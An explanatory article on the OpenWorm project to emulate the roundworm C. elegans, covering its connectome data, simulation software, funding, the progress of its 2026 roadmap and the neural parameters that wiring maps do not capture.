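# OpenWorm and the attempt to emulate the worm C. elegans

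## The worm, the OpenWorm project and what would count as success

OpenWorm is an open-science project to build a computer model of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in enough biological detail that the model moves and reacts as the animal does. A small group of programmers and scientists founded it in 2011, and volunteers have done most of the work since, publishing their code and data as they go. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of how they connect since 1986. This makes it the usual first candidate for whole brain emulation, which means building a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces the causes of its behaviour at some chosen level of detail. But the map has not been enough, and in 2025 a researcher who works on the problem, writing in the magazine Asterisk, still described worm simulation as unsolved after more than 25 years of attempts.

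### The animal and its wiring diagram

*C. elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long that lives in soil and feeds on bacteria. According to OpenWorm's timeline of the field, Émile Maupas first described it in 1900, from Algerian soil, and Sydney Brenner of the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge proposed it as a laboratory animal in 1963. Most of the worms are hermaphrodites, each with exactly 959 body cells. Of these, 302 are neurons and 95 are the body-wall muscle cells that bend the worm when it crawls or swims.

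A neuron is a cell that receives signals and passes them on at synapses, the points of contact where one neuron affects the next, either by releasing a chemical or by letting electric current through directly. A connectome, or wiring diagram, maps which neurons connect to which others. Simulating a connectome on a computer also requires parameters, numbers that describe how strongly one neuron affects another, how easily a neuron responds and how its membrane stores charge. The microscope images used to make a connectome do not show these parameters.

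Researchers want to emulate the worm mainly because it is small. The fruit fly's connectome contains over 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has roughly a hundred billion. The worm's size also makes it possible to film its whole brain. Light microscopes can film active neurons only to a depth of about 750 microns, which, according to Asterisk, limits whole-brain filming to worms, flies and larval zebrafish. Biologists also have the worm's full genome and a large database of how normal and mutant worms move, but they still do not understand the animal. *OpenWorm*, a 2018 overview by project members Sarma, Lee and colleagues, said that even simple crawling and swimming remained unexplained.

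John White, in Brenner's group, published the first connectome in 1986 after thirteen years of work. His team cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and followed each neuron from one slice to the next. Larson (2026) reports in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* that the team traced 302 neurons and more than 7,000 synapses by hand. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the work cost $16,500 per neuron, which comes to about $5 million for the whole nervous system.

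White's map was pieced together from five animals, so it doesn't show the nervous system of any single worm. The images of the nerve ring, the dense bundle of fibres that makes up most of the worm's brain, came from one larva and one adult. In a 2021 re-analysis of those images, catalogued by Peixoto in *celegans_contactome*, Brittin and colleagues compared the left and right sides of both animals and sorted the connections by how many of the four sides they appeared on. Some appeared on only one, so the common statement that all worms share one fixed wiring pattern is an approximation.

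Later teams mapped more animals. Zanichelli and colleagues list ten complete worm connectomes and one composite, covering both sexes and five stages of development, from papers by Varshney et al. (2011), Cook et al. (2019), Brittin et al. (2020) and Witvliet et al. (2021). Modellers now have to choose among these maps. OpenWorm used Varshney's in 2014 and has since built its Connectome Toolbox, which lets its software for generating nervous-system models start from any of the collected datasets.

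The choice of connectome can affect a model's results. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used connectomes from worms of different ages, derived in three different ways, as the fixed core of an artificial neural network and trained only a small output stage. Scores on the test tasks depended heavily on how the connectome had been derived, and randomised networks of the same size often did better than the real wiring. The tasks were not ones the worm performs, so the scores are only weak evidence of how well the wiring serves the worm, but they give modellers a reason to check whether a result holds with a different connectome.

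### Simulation, emulation and the tests

Following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, terms that are often used interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style convincingly, but when asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

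They also propose a floor, the "minimal brain emulation", below which a model counts only as a simulation. They grade models on seven dimensions:

- accuracy of the connections
- share of the neurons included
- variety of cell types
- plasticity, meaning change with experience
- detail within each neuron
- chemical modulation
- time resolution

They use "whole brain" to mean at least 90% of the neurons, or 272 of the worm's 302. A model that meets this minimum is only a candidate, and how faithfully it matches the animal is measured separately.

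OpenWorm's members had taken a similar position a decade earlier. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, called a model that behaves identically to the worm "necessary, but not sufficient", because biologists could not relate their laboratory measurements to a model with no biology in it. But they argued that a model that leaves out some processes and still reproduces the whole animal's behaviour has captured the important part of what the nervous system does. The definition of emulation also leaves someone to choose the level of detail.

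They described a test for judging behaviour that the computer scientist David Harel had adapted from the Turing test. An expert chooses the conditions and what to measure, receives unlabelled data from a real worm and a simulated one, and tries to identify the simulated one. A pass covers only the conditions tried, and it no longer counts if someone later finds a new way to tell the two apart.

The Asterisk essay sets prediction as the standard. A simulated worm on simulated agar should do what a real worm does from the same starting conditions. It should also respond as a real worm does to a poke or a light, and keep matching the animal over time without accumulating error. The disturbances make this test demanding, because a program fitted to recordings of undisturbed crawling can reproduce crawling without modeling the worm's sense of touch. Such a program would fail to respond correctly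 to a poke.

In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, Jeff Kaufman (2014) proposed a test of whether a simulation reproduces what individual worms have learned. He was responding to news reports that scientists had uploaded a worm. "Upload" is the popular word for an emulation made from one particular animal or person. Worms can learn, for instance, that a certain temperature goes with food, and then seek out that temperature. They grow no new neurons or connections when they learn, so Kaufman reasoned that learning must change the strengths of existing connections. In his test, researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus one way and another group to respond the opposite way, then scan and simulate both groups. If the simulated worms respond as their originals did, the scan has captured something that the shared wiring diagram lacks. Kaufman also wanted the simulated worms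 to be capable of similar learning.

A good model of a typical worm might pass the prediction test, at least if experimenters compared it with the normal range of real worms. It would fail Kaufman's test, because one typical worm cannot respond in opposite ways to the same stimulus. A model could also pass Kaufman's test and fail the prediction test, if the scan preserved a trained response but the model's behavior otherwise diverged from the animal's within minutes. Both tests can be run without looking inside the model. A pass would be evidence of emulation, but to settle the matter researchers would have to compare the activity of the model's neurons with that of the worm's.

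### How the project began

Plans to simulate the whole worm are older than OpenWorm. Groups in Oregon and Tokyo announced such projects in the late 1990s but finished neither. Around 2004, a group at Hiroshima University built a simulated worm that backed away from a virtual poke, though the researchers had used machine learning to find connection strengths that produced the response. In about 2007, two software engineers, Giovanni Idili and Matteo Cantarelli, talked about simulating the worm but dropped the idea because they knew too little neuroscience.

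On 1 January 2010 Idili posted a New Year's resolution on Twitter: "simulate the whole C. elegans brain (302 neurons)!" He addressed it to the Whole Brain Catalog, a project that collected data on mouse brains. Stephen Larson, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, who worked on the Catalog, took up the idea and pitched it that August in a five-minute talk at Ignite San Diego. In early January 2011 Larson called for volunteers, at first to contribute to the Catalog. Idili replied by proposing the worm again and brought in Cantarelli. On a Skype call, the three agreed to start a project, and Larson suggested the name. The other co-founder was Timothy Busbice, who had also answered the call for volunteers. He later built a robot controlled by the worm's wiring diagram.

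On 24 January Idili came across CyberElegans, a simulation of the worm's muscles and neurons that Andrey Palyanov had started in Russia in 2007 and Sergey Khayrulin had joined in 2010. According to OpenWorm's timeline, the two Russians immediately agreed to join forces. They went on to develop Sibernetic, the project's physics software for the worm's body. OpenWorm made its first release that September.

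### Who does the work, and who pays

By 2018 more than 90 people from 16 countries had contributed to the project, which had "no central source of funding", according to Sarma and colleagues. Many were professional software engineers, and several core members held university posts. Nobody formally assigned roles, and keen volunteers became leaders by taking the initiative. A task could sit on the project's website for months until someone with the right skills took it on. Fewer people were at work in any given week than the list of contributors suggests. The project's chat workspace had 171 members, of whom 43 were active weekly.

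The OpenWorm Foundation is a tax-exempt non-profit founded in 2016. Larson is its executive director. It has a board of directors and a scientific advisory board, which is responsible for scientific direction.

OpenWorm's big public fundraiser was a Kickstarter campaign in spring 2014, before the foundation existed, with a target of $120,000. With a few days left, the campaign had about 540 backers and $65,000 (Larson 2014, *Last 2 days for OpenWorm Kickstarter*). With two hours to go, Gleeson told the mailing list that it was just over $6,000 short (2014, *Very nearly there*). It closed at about $121,000. Backers could get WormSim, a version of the worm that ran in a web browser. Most of the money was for core engineering, and the rest was for administration and educational outreach, according to Boing Boing's *Kickstarting OpenWorm* (2014).

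The foundation's income since then is not public. *Openworm Foundation*, a page in the charity database Cause IQ, lists filings for 2018, 2020 and 2021 but gives no revenue figure. All three filings are on Form 990-N, a short electronic notice that small charities may generally use if their gross receipts are normally $50,000 a year or less, according to the IRS's *Annual electronic filing requirement for small exempt organizations*. OpenWorm's donations page prices a year of full-time work by a doctoral student or junior developer at $40,000, so the foundation's normal income in the years with filings would have covered at most one such person.

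Other institutions have paid for some of the labour. Google Summer of Code, which sponsors newcomers to work on open-source software, supported two OpenWorm volunteers in 2014, one in 2015 and others since. Amazon donated computing credits in 2015. The project also offers $500 studentships to junior researchers who convert their published work for use in OpenWorm; one student, Austin Klein, overhauled the whole simulation package. Padraig Gleeson's group at University College London has been the main academic base in recent years, and the university has advertised a research fellowship to work with him on several parts of the project. Larson was also chief executive of a company, MetaCell, when the podcast Data Skeptic (2024) interviewed him.

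In 2026 White gave the foundation his share of that year's Wiley Prize in Biomedical Sciences. Larson called it the largest single gift in the foundation's history but did not state the amount. The money will pay for adding newer connectomes to the project's online worm browser and for student travel to conferences, which suggests that the foundation spends on a small scale.

An offshoot called DevoWorm applies the same approach to the worm's development, using data on embryos to model how a single cell becomes a body. Bradly Alicea reports on its work, and the group marked its tenth anniversary in 2024. Many of OpenWorm's Google-sponsored students have worked on DevoWorm rather than on the adult worm.

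### What the founders said it was for

Idili's resolution was about a brain, but by the time of the Kickstarter the project was promising a whole digital animal. Next Nature's *OpenWorm the first digital organism* (2014) said the purpose was to better understand the human brain. Business Insider's *The First Multi-Cellular Digital Organism Is About To Be Brought To Life* reported that the co-founders also hoped to learn about Parkinson's and Alzheimer's diseases, which have "proto-equivalents" in the worm.

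Brain emulation was a minor theme. In an online discussion from the same year, *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, a donor worried that the work might hasten emulated minds or a dangerous brain-like AI. The project's coordinator (Larson's title) replied that better models of cells would help with tissue repair, diagnosis and treatment regardless of what happened with emulation. The coordinator added that somebody would probably do such work anyway, and that public results were less likely to concentrate power in a few hands.

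The project's papers set narrower goals. Szigeti and colleagues wanted a framework in which different groups could build a family of worm models, each suited to its own question, and explicitly did not seek a single definitive model. A year later, Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues (2015), in *The OpenWorm Project*, set two long-term goals. The model should behave in ways statistically indistinguishable from recordings of real worms in a variety of environments, and it should be faithful to the worm's biology. By 2018 the emphasis had moved to making the model useful in the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues imagined biologists using it to delete a cell's connections, alter an ion channel (a protein pore that shapes a cell's electrical behaviour) or test a drug before experimenting on real worms.

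The 2015 behavioural goal is close to the prediction test, but it is to match worms in general rather than one worm from one starting point. None of these statements includes a commitment to copy a particular worm and its memories, so failing Kaufman's test would not be a failure by OpenWorm's own standard. It would still be evidence against any claim that the result was an upload.

The project's scope has kept growing. A roadmap that OpenWorm (2026) drafted in February describes the mission as creating "the world's first virtual organism in a computer" and sets out a path from the present simulation of 302 neurons to one of all 959 cells. Of the more than twenty design documents planned, the project had published one on its documentation site.

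## How OpenWorm builds its simulated worm, and how far it has got

OpenWorm's simulation is a chain of separate programs. Databases supply facts about the worm to models of its ion channels and neurons, the model neurons drive model muscles, and the muscles bend a model body. *Integration of predictive-corrective incompressible SPH and Hodgkin-Huxley based models* (Vella, Palyanov and colleagues, 2013) describes a plan for the central link, which joins electrical models of cells to a physics model of the body. Sarma and colleagues adopted the rule that the whole simulation needs no more biological detail than the separate models other researchers have already produced. The smallest parts it models are ion channels.

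### Collecting the facts

PyOpenWorm, the first program in the chain, is a Python library that lets other programs look up published data on the worm's anatomy and physiology. The data come from WormBase and WormAtlas, two reference sites for worm biologists, and from papers on the connectome and on neuropeptides (signalling molecules that can act on neurons with no direct connection to their source). These sources use different formats and sometimes different definitions of the same term, so without a common library every modeller would have to reconcile them. The library takes only data with an original source, and automatic tests check that each biological fact has a reference. The project later renamed the library owmeta. Its latest release dates from October 2020, according to OpenWorm's list of code repositories.

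Modellers now get wiring data from the Connectome Toolbox, which holds more than 30 datasets. Some cover neuropeptide signalling or functional connectivity, which is how much activity in one neuron changes activity in another, measured in living worms. The default dataset is the 2019 map by Cook and colleagues. Under *DD002* (2026), OpenWorm's design document for the nervous system, contributors can change the properties of a connection but can't add or remove one. Otherwise they could invent connections to make the output look right.

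### Ion channels and the membrane equation

ChannelWorm turns laboratory recordings of ion channels into equations. Contributors trace the curves in published graphs, and a search algorithm finds parameters that reproduce them. Sarma and colleagues chose to model the worm at the level of ion channels partly because they wanted to simulate the effects of drugs, and partly because their muscle models depended on ion channels anyway. They found that direct electrical recordings existed for only a small minority of the worm's channels. For the rest, they planned to adapt data from related channels in other organisms.

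The equations take a form that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. A cell's membrane stores charge, and its voltage changes as current flows in or out. For one neuron:

C dV/dt = Σ gₖ pₖ (Eₖ − V) + Iₛ + Iⱼ + Iₓ

- C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt.
- V is the voltage across the membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes with time t.
- Σ means adding up the currents through each type of ion channel, k.
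- gₖ is the conductance of channel type k when all its pores are open, that is, how easily current passes.
- pₖ is the fraction of those pores open at the moment, from 0 to 1. For most channels it depends on the voltage, with a delay.
- Eₖ is the reversal potential, the voltage at which current through that channel type stops and changes direction.
- Iₛ is the current from chemical synapses, Iⱼ the current from gap junctions (direct electrical connections to other cells), and Iₓ any current that the modeller injects.

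OpenWorm's standard neuron has four channel types: a leak that is always open, a slow potassium channel, a fast potassium channel, and a calcium channel. Open potassium channels pull the neuron's voltage down toward their reversal potential of −60 millivolts, and open calcium channels push it up toward theirs, +40 millivolts.

All 302 simulated neurons have the same four ion channels with the same values. OpenWorm borrowed the channels' behaviour from Boyle and Cohen's 2008 model of worm muscle, because few recordings from neurons were available. *The c302 modelling framework for C. elegans*, OpenWorm's user guide to the network software, labels the leak values in its example settings "BlindGuess".

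### Building the network

Software called c302 assembles these cells into a network. Nobody knew how much detail a model needed to reproduce the worm's behaviour, so Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018, *c302*) designed it to generate the same wiring at several levels of detail, for the whole nervous system or a chosen part.

| Level | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| A | Add up their input and fire a spike at a threshold | Respond only to spikes |
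| B | As A, with a running measure of recent firing | Adds direct electrical connections |
| C | Single compartment with ion channels, following the membrane equation | Chemical synapses respond to spikes; electrical connections as in B |
| C1 | As C | Chemical synapses transmit continuously |
| D | As C, but with the cell's branching shape, divided into many compartments | As C, with a continuous version, D1 |

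The default is C1. Most worm neurons vary their voltage smoothly instead of firing spikes, so levels A and B are useful mainly for testing the wiring. Level D is the most realistic, but OpenWorm judged it too slow to use for all 302 neurons. The user guide warns that some configurations do not yet give realistic results.

c302 writes its networks in NeuroML, a standard format for describing neurons and their connections. Several simulators can run models in this format, so other groups can reuse them without adopting the rest of OpenWorm's software. On the website Open Source Brain, visitors can inspect the networks in 3D, change parameters and run simulations in a browser.

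The connectome does not include the strength of the connection between two neurons, so by default c302 sets it by multiplying a baseline conductance by the number of contacts between them. It treats a synapse as inhibitory if the sending neuron releases the transmitter GABA and as excitatory otherwise, a rule that Gleeson and colleagues describe as a first approximation.

The modellers tested the software on forward crawling, using 39 neurons and the body-wall muscles. They gave every connection in this test the same weight, regardless of how many contacts it had. Over five simulated seconds, waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm. But the modellers supplied the rhythm by injecting regular pulses of current into the first two motor neurons in the chain and directly into the head muscles. They also chose the signs of the connections to suit forward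 crawling, and added links between neighbouring motor neurons to stand in for the worm's sense of its own bending. The result is evidence that a circuit of this kind can pass a wave along the body, but it doesn't show how the worm produces the rhythm.

### From muscle calcium to a moving body

Calcium triggers contraction in real muscle, so OpenWorm uses it to link the electrical and mechanical models. When a model muscle's voltage rises, its calcium channels open and calcium builds up inside the muscle, then drains away with a time constant of about 11.6 milliseconds. OpenWorm's *DD003* (2026) defines the muscle's activation as its calcium level divided by the level that gives full contraction, up to a maximum of 1. Force is proportional to activation. Real muscle is more complicated, but Boyle and Cohen had found that a simple rule was enough to reproduce crawling, and the measurements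 needed for a fuller model of worm muscle do not exist.

The same document mistakenly describes the muscles' slow potassium conductance as 5,000 times smaller than the neurons', which could mislead contributors. The neuron value listed in *DD002* is only five times the muscle value. The mistake probably comes from confusing siemens with millisiemens.

Sibernetic calculates how the body moves. It uses smoothed particle hydrodynamics, a method that represents fluids and soft solids as particles and works out the properties at any point from the particles nearby. Palyanov and Khayrulin (2026), in *DD001*, describe a worm and its surroundings made of about 100,000 particles. Roughly 50,000 are liquid and represent the fluid inside the worm, 40,000 are elastic and form the body wall, with springs between them, and 10,000 mark the boundaries of the environment. The density at particle i is:

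ρᵢ = Σⱼ mⱼ W(rᵢⱼ, h)

Here mⱼ is the mass of a nearby particle j, rᵢⱼ is its distance from i, and W is a weight that shrinks with distance and reaches zero at h. Where particles crowd together, the density rises and the program calculates a pressure that pushes them apart.

Water barely compresses, but the basic method lets its density fluctuate, which creates false pressure waves. Sibernetic therefore uses a version called predictive-corrective incompressible smoothed particle hydrodynamics. At each step of 20 microseconds, the program predicts where the particles will go, checks the density there and corrects the pressures. It repeats this, usually three to seven times, until the density is close enough to that of water. The worm has no skeleton, so its muscles work against the pressure of the fluid inside it. OpenWorm abandoned its early prototypes, which used only masses and springs,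 because they lacked this pressure.

### One signal, from motor neuron to bend

DB3 is one of the motor neurons that excite the muscles along the worm's back, its dorsal side. Suppose that current from its neighbour DB2 raises DB3's voltage. DB3's synapses then open gradually, and the current through each one into the receiving cell is:

I = g s (E − V)

Here g is the synapse's maximum conductance, s is the fraction open, E is the synapse's reversal potential and V is the receiving cell's voltage. (OpenWorm's document prints the difference the other way round, which, combined with its own membrane equation, would turn excitation into inhibition.)

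DB3 connects to a VD neuron, which inhibits muscles on the worm's belly side. OpenWorm sets g at 0.09 nanosiemens for synapses between neurons. A fully open synapse passes 0.09 × 40 = 3.6 picoamperes when E and V differ by 40 millivolts. The model neuron is a sphere only five microns across, so this current alone would at first raise its voltage by about 4.6 millivolts per millisecond.

Under the default rule that Gleeson and colleagues describe, that figure grows with the number of contacts, so ten contacts with this baseline would pass 36 picoamperes. Their crawling example uses a different setting, under which ten contacts count the same as one. The 2026 design document also uses 0.09 nanosiemens for every chemical synapse between neurons and lists this as a known approximation.

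DB3 also excites a dorsal muscle. Synapses from nerve to muscle are stronger, typically 0.5 to 1 nanosiemens, so the same voltage difference drives a current of 20 to 40 picoamperes. The muscle's voltage rises and calcium enters. If the calcium reaches half the level needed for full contraction, activation is 0.5 and the muscle pulls with half its maximum force of 2.7 nanonewtons. Sibernetic applies the pull by stiffening the springs that represent that muscle. The dorsal side shortens while the VD neuron relaxes the muscles on the opposite side, and that part of the body bends towards the back. Meanwhile, DB3 excites DB4, and the next part of the body begins to bend.

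In a real worm, bending the body also stimulates neurons that sense stretch. OpenWorm's standard model sends no signals from the body back to the neurons, so it is not a closed loop. Sarma and colleagues were developing this feedback in 2018, and the 2026 roadmap still lists it as future work.

### Checking and displaying the movement

OpenWorm tests its models as well as its code. A code test might check that a new entry reaches the database. The model tests, written with a Python library called SciUnit, compare a model's output with experimental data. One might check whether a model ion channel responds to voltage as the real one did.

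OpenWorm compares the whole simulated worm with an open database of worm behaviour, which Yemini and colleagues described in 2013 and which is based on films from the Schafer laboratory. OpenWorm wrote an analysis toolbox to extract the same measurements from the simulated worm's outline and apply the same statistics. It aims to match real worms within 15% on speed, wavelength, frequency and amplitude, and to have the movement correctly classified as crawling or swimming.

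The project built Geppetto, a web platform for running and viewing biological simulations, to display its results. WormSim, the browser worm that Kickstarter backers received, ran on Geppetto. By 2018 newer displays had replaced it, including one that showed the connectome inside the worm's body. Geppetto's latest listed release dates from 2019. The project also maintains the Worm Browser, a 3D atlas of the worm's cells. Its roadmap includes a proposal to combine the atlas and the simulation in a "WormSim 2.0" with all 959 cells.

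### The state of the model in 2026

People often asked when they could turn the simulation on. In 2018 Sarma and colleagues replied that prototype code already used c302 to drive the Sibernetic body, but that its level of detail was "inadequate for biological research". They named realistic ion-channel models as a key missing part.

OpenWorm's 2026 roadmap, a draft awaiting the founder's review, describes a working simulation of 302 identical neurons and 95 muscles. In that simulation, signals travel only from the neurons to the body. OpenWorm's own history lists four shortcomings of its 2014 prototype: identical neurons, parameters written into the code, no internal organs and no validation against experiments. According to the roadmap, the first three still apply.

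The roadmap claims that the simulated worm's speed, body curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of a real worm's. But the run it describes lasts 15 milliseconds, which is too short to measure a wave's frequency. Sibernetic's worm crawls at about 0.36 cycles per second, so the run covers about half a percent of a cycle. At the 0.3 to 0.8 cycles per second of real worms, it would cover between 0.5% and 1.2%.

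Longer runs are possible, and OpenWorm has published a film of one that covers five simulated seconds, or nearly two crawling cycles. According to the roadmap, however, the video software now runs out of memory after two simulated seconds. Someone would still have to compare such a run with real worms, but the toolbox for doing so is broken. OpenWorm's *Projects Overview* marks it "Revival needed", and the roadmap lists the scripts for extracting and comparing the worm's path as missing.

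The 15% claim probably rests on earlier tests of the body. Palyanov and Khayrulin list these results from a 2018 paper they wrote with Larson:

| Measure | Simulated worm | Real worms |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling speed (mm/s) | 0.13–0.15 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Crawling frequency (cycles/s) | 0.36–0.37 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Crawling wavelength (mm) | 0.62–0.72 | 0.65 |
| Swimming speed (mm/s) | 0.26–0.41 | 0.29 ± 0.03 |
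| Swimming frequency (cycles/s) | 1.76–1.83 | 1.74 ± 0.16 |
| Swimming wavelength (mm) | 0.43–0.47 | 0.46 |

Most of these match well, though the fastest simulated swimming is about 40% above the real average. According to *Biological Neurons Are Different From Neural Networks*, a conference abstract from the project, the modellers made Sibernetic's worm crawl and swim by feeding sine waves directly to its muscles. If they did the same in the 2018 tests, they chose the frequency themselves, so a match on frequency isn't evidence about the nervous system. The speeds depend on how the body pushes against its surroundings, so they are better evidence, but only about the body physics. The abstract also describes using machine learning to fit part of the c302 network to produce the same sine waves. Such a network could move the body realistically without working the way the worm's nervous system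 does.

### The schedule and the use of AI

The roadmap gives target dates for its next milestones, though it also states that it commits to no dates for whole phases of work:

- mid-June 2026: software that contributors can build and test with simple commands, including automatic comparisons with real worms
- September 2026: 128 distinct classes of neuron in place of one
- December 2026: a worm that senses touch and backs away from a tap, with neuropeptide signalling
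- June 2027: a working pharynx (the feeding organ), intestine and egg-laying system

On 4 December 2026 the roadmap still listed the work for all four as proposed. The roadmap was still at version 1.0, so the code may be further along than the page indicates. OpenWorm estimated that the June work would take only about 133 hours, but had not named a leader for any of the work's five parts. Sarma and colleagues were already working towards the tap response in 2018.

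The September milestone also has two different standards for success. One requires a correlation above 0.5 between the model's functional connectivity and measurements from real worms. The other requires only a 20% improvement on the model with identical neurons. In the roadmap's example, that means going from 0.3 to 0.36, which would still fail the first standard.

Contributors have made more visible progress on Sibernetic. The version that produced the published results uses OpenCL to run on graphics processors. Chip makers are gradually abandoning OpenCL, so contributors are rewriting Sibernetic for newer systems. Palyanov and Khayrulin report that the version for Apple computers matches the original within 5% on a falling cube and a single spring, but they are still working on the swimming worm. The new version can also calculate how a small change in each physical parameter would alter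 the movement, which makes it possible to tune the body automatically.

The project has also begun to use AI. OpenWorm has released a prototype that uses customised language models to help constrain and check models of the worm, and the roadmap proposes using AI models of proteins to predict how ion channels behave. OpenWorm's *DD003 Draft GitHub Issues* labels some programming tasks "ai-workable", and the design documents assign an AI reviewer, Mind-of-a-Worm, to check proposed changes to the code. This could help a project that depends on volunteers, but the reviewer's checklist includes a comparison with real worm movement for any change that might affect behaviour, and that comparison can't be automated until someone repairs the toolbox.

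## What the wiring diagram leaves out, and three ways to supply it

Suppose a worm's touch neuron connects to two others, one that drives the animal forward and one that drives it backward. If the touch neuron inhibits the forward neuron and excites the backward one, a poke makes the worm retreat. If it excites the forward neuron and inhibits the backward one, the same poke makes the worm speed up. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. If the touch neuron excites both, the outcome depends on the strengths of the connections. For example, if each target neuron starts with an activity of 1, and the touch neuron adds 3 to the backward neuron and 1 to the forward one, their activities become 4 and 2, and the worm moves backward. If the two strengths are swapped, it moves forward.

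Each connection of unknown sign doubles the number of possible circuits, so ten of them allow 1,024. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues, 2026) takes its signs from EleganSign, a database of signs predicted from neurotransmitters and gene expression. EleganSign has predicted signs for 1,740 of the worm's chemical connections and lists 1,864 as unknown or complex. If each of those 1,864 could be positive or negative, the number of possible circuits would have 562 digits. Most of them would probably not make a worm crawl, so comparing them with the worm's behaviour would rule out a great many, but there is no reason to expect only one to remain.

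### The missing parameters

Signs are only part of what a modeller has to find. The full list is longer:

- Synaptic weights. Microscope images show how many contacts two neurons share, but not how much effect each contact has.
- Synaptic signs. Even EleganSign's 1,740 are predictions, which nobody derived from recordings of one neuron affecting another.
- Ion channels and membrane properties. These include which channels a neuron has, how many of each, and how much charge its membrane stores. The accurate way to measure them is patch clamping, which means placing an electrode on each cell by hand. Asterisk puts the practical limit at about three neurons at once.
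- Signals that travel outside synapses, carried by neuropeptides and by monoamines such as dopamine and serotonin.
- Differences between animals. The same neuron may differ in size or electrical capacity from worm to worm, in addition to the differences in wiring.
- The rules of learning. Experience changes synaptic weights and also the threshold at which a neuron responds, so a model needs to know how these values change as well as what they are.

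The largest omission may be the signals that travel outside synapses. A 2023 map by Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues contains 31,479 peptide-receptor interactions between neurons, several times the number of synapses that White's team traced. A 2016 map, catalogued by Peixoto in *celegans_extrasynaptic*, covered only 15 neuropeptides and 12 receptors. That map draws a link wherever one neuron makes a signalling molecule and another makes a receptor for it, however far apart they are. Maps inferred this way show which neurons could influence each other, but not how often or how strongly they do.

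### Switching on one neuron at a time

The best evidence that these omissions matter comes from a Princeton experiment reported in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light, to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time while they filmed the others with calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when calcium enters them. For each pair, they recorded whether the second neuron responded, in which direction, how strongly and how fast. They measured 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of the ordered pairs among the 188 neurons in the atlas.

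The signals differed from what models based on anatomy predicted. To find out why, the team repeated the measurements in mutant worms that cannot properly release the packets that hold neuropeptides. Some responses disappeared, many of them between neurons with no direct connection. Some of the lost responses had taken less than a second, so neuropeptides can act quickly as well as having a slow background influence on mood or appetite. The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the anatomical models did.

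A response in this atlas can pass through several intermediate neurons, so it doesn't give the weight of any one synapse. The atlas also covers only the head and combines data from many worms. But it directly tests the assumption behind most connectome models, and the assumption did poorly. Modellers have been slow to respond. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* simulated the synaptic wiring and found that neurons fell into groups meaningfully different from those in Randi's atlas. The paper notes that its model leaves out extrasynaptic signalling, although the two sets of neurons did not match well enough for a direct comparison.

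### Measuring the living worm

The most direct remedy is to measure the missing values. David Dalrymple set out to do this at MIT in about 2011, in a project called Nemaload. He compared a connectome to a circuit schematic with every component erased except the wires. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a later review on the forum LessWrong, describes his plan. An automated instrument would disturb individual neurons with light thousands of times and record how the network responded. A statistical model would use each result to choose the most informative disturbance next. The worm suited this plan because it is transparent and individuals are almost genetically identical, though its round body bends light like a lens.

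Dalrymple left Nemaload in 2012, before it had produced a working simulation. He later wrote that with $1 million in seed money he would not have had to cancel it when he did. Someone who heard him discuss it at a 2020 workshop recalled him blaming technical constraints instead, and saying that the necessary technology could by then be built but nobody was interested in it. The two accounts are compatible, because he needed money to develop an instrument that did not yet exist. Randi's team later carried out the project's central step, stimulating single neurons while filming the rest, which suggests that Nemaload's approach was sound but premature.

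Several groups have since proposed doing this on a much larger scale. In 2023 Gal Haspel and more than thirty colleagues called for a joint effort to reverse-engineer the whole nervous system by learning how each neuron's output depends on its inputs. They envisaged hundreds of thousands of experiments and planned to combine data across animals, which is possible because biologists can identify the same neurons in every worm.

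The 2025 essay in Asterisk proposes a similar programme and explains what has changed since Nemaload. Light-sheet microscopes, which light up a thin slice of the animal at once instead of scanning it point by point, can now film the whole brain in real time, and calcium indicators developed between 2013 and 2015 are much brighter than earlier ones. The plan is to collect recordings from thousands of worms, then use symbolic regression, a method that searches for formulas that fit data, to work out each neuron's capacitance and each connection's strength.

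*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), by Boyden and Körding, two of Haspel's co-authors, puts more weight on making several kinds of measurement on the same animal. Researchers would stimulate and film a living worm's neurons, then enlarge its preserved body with a swelling gel, a technique called expansion microscopy, and map its wiring and molecules. With enough worms, they could learn which molecules give a neuron which electrical behaviour. Existing datasets cannot show this because the wiring, gene activity and recordings came from different animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommended the same strategy a month earlier and described datasets that match structure to function in one individual as exceptionally rare.

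Combining recordings from thousands of worms produces a model of a typical worm, which might pass the Asterisk author's prediction test but would fail Kaufman's test of learned responses. Measuring everything in one worm could in principle preserve what that worm had learned.

The case for measurement is strong because a measured response includes the effects of mechanisms nobody has identified yet. If switching on neuron A raises the activity of neuron B, modelers can use that fact without knowing whether a synapse or a neuropeptide carried the signal. But the effects of stimulating several neurons may not simply add up. A neuron that doesn't respond to either of two inputs alone may respond to both together. There are 302 neurons to stimulate singly and 45,451 pairs to stimulate together, plus larger groups, different stimulus strengths and different states of the worm, such as hunger.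 Dalrymple's idea of using a statistical model to choose the next experiment was meant to avoid testing every combination.

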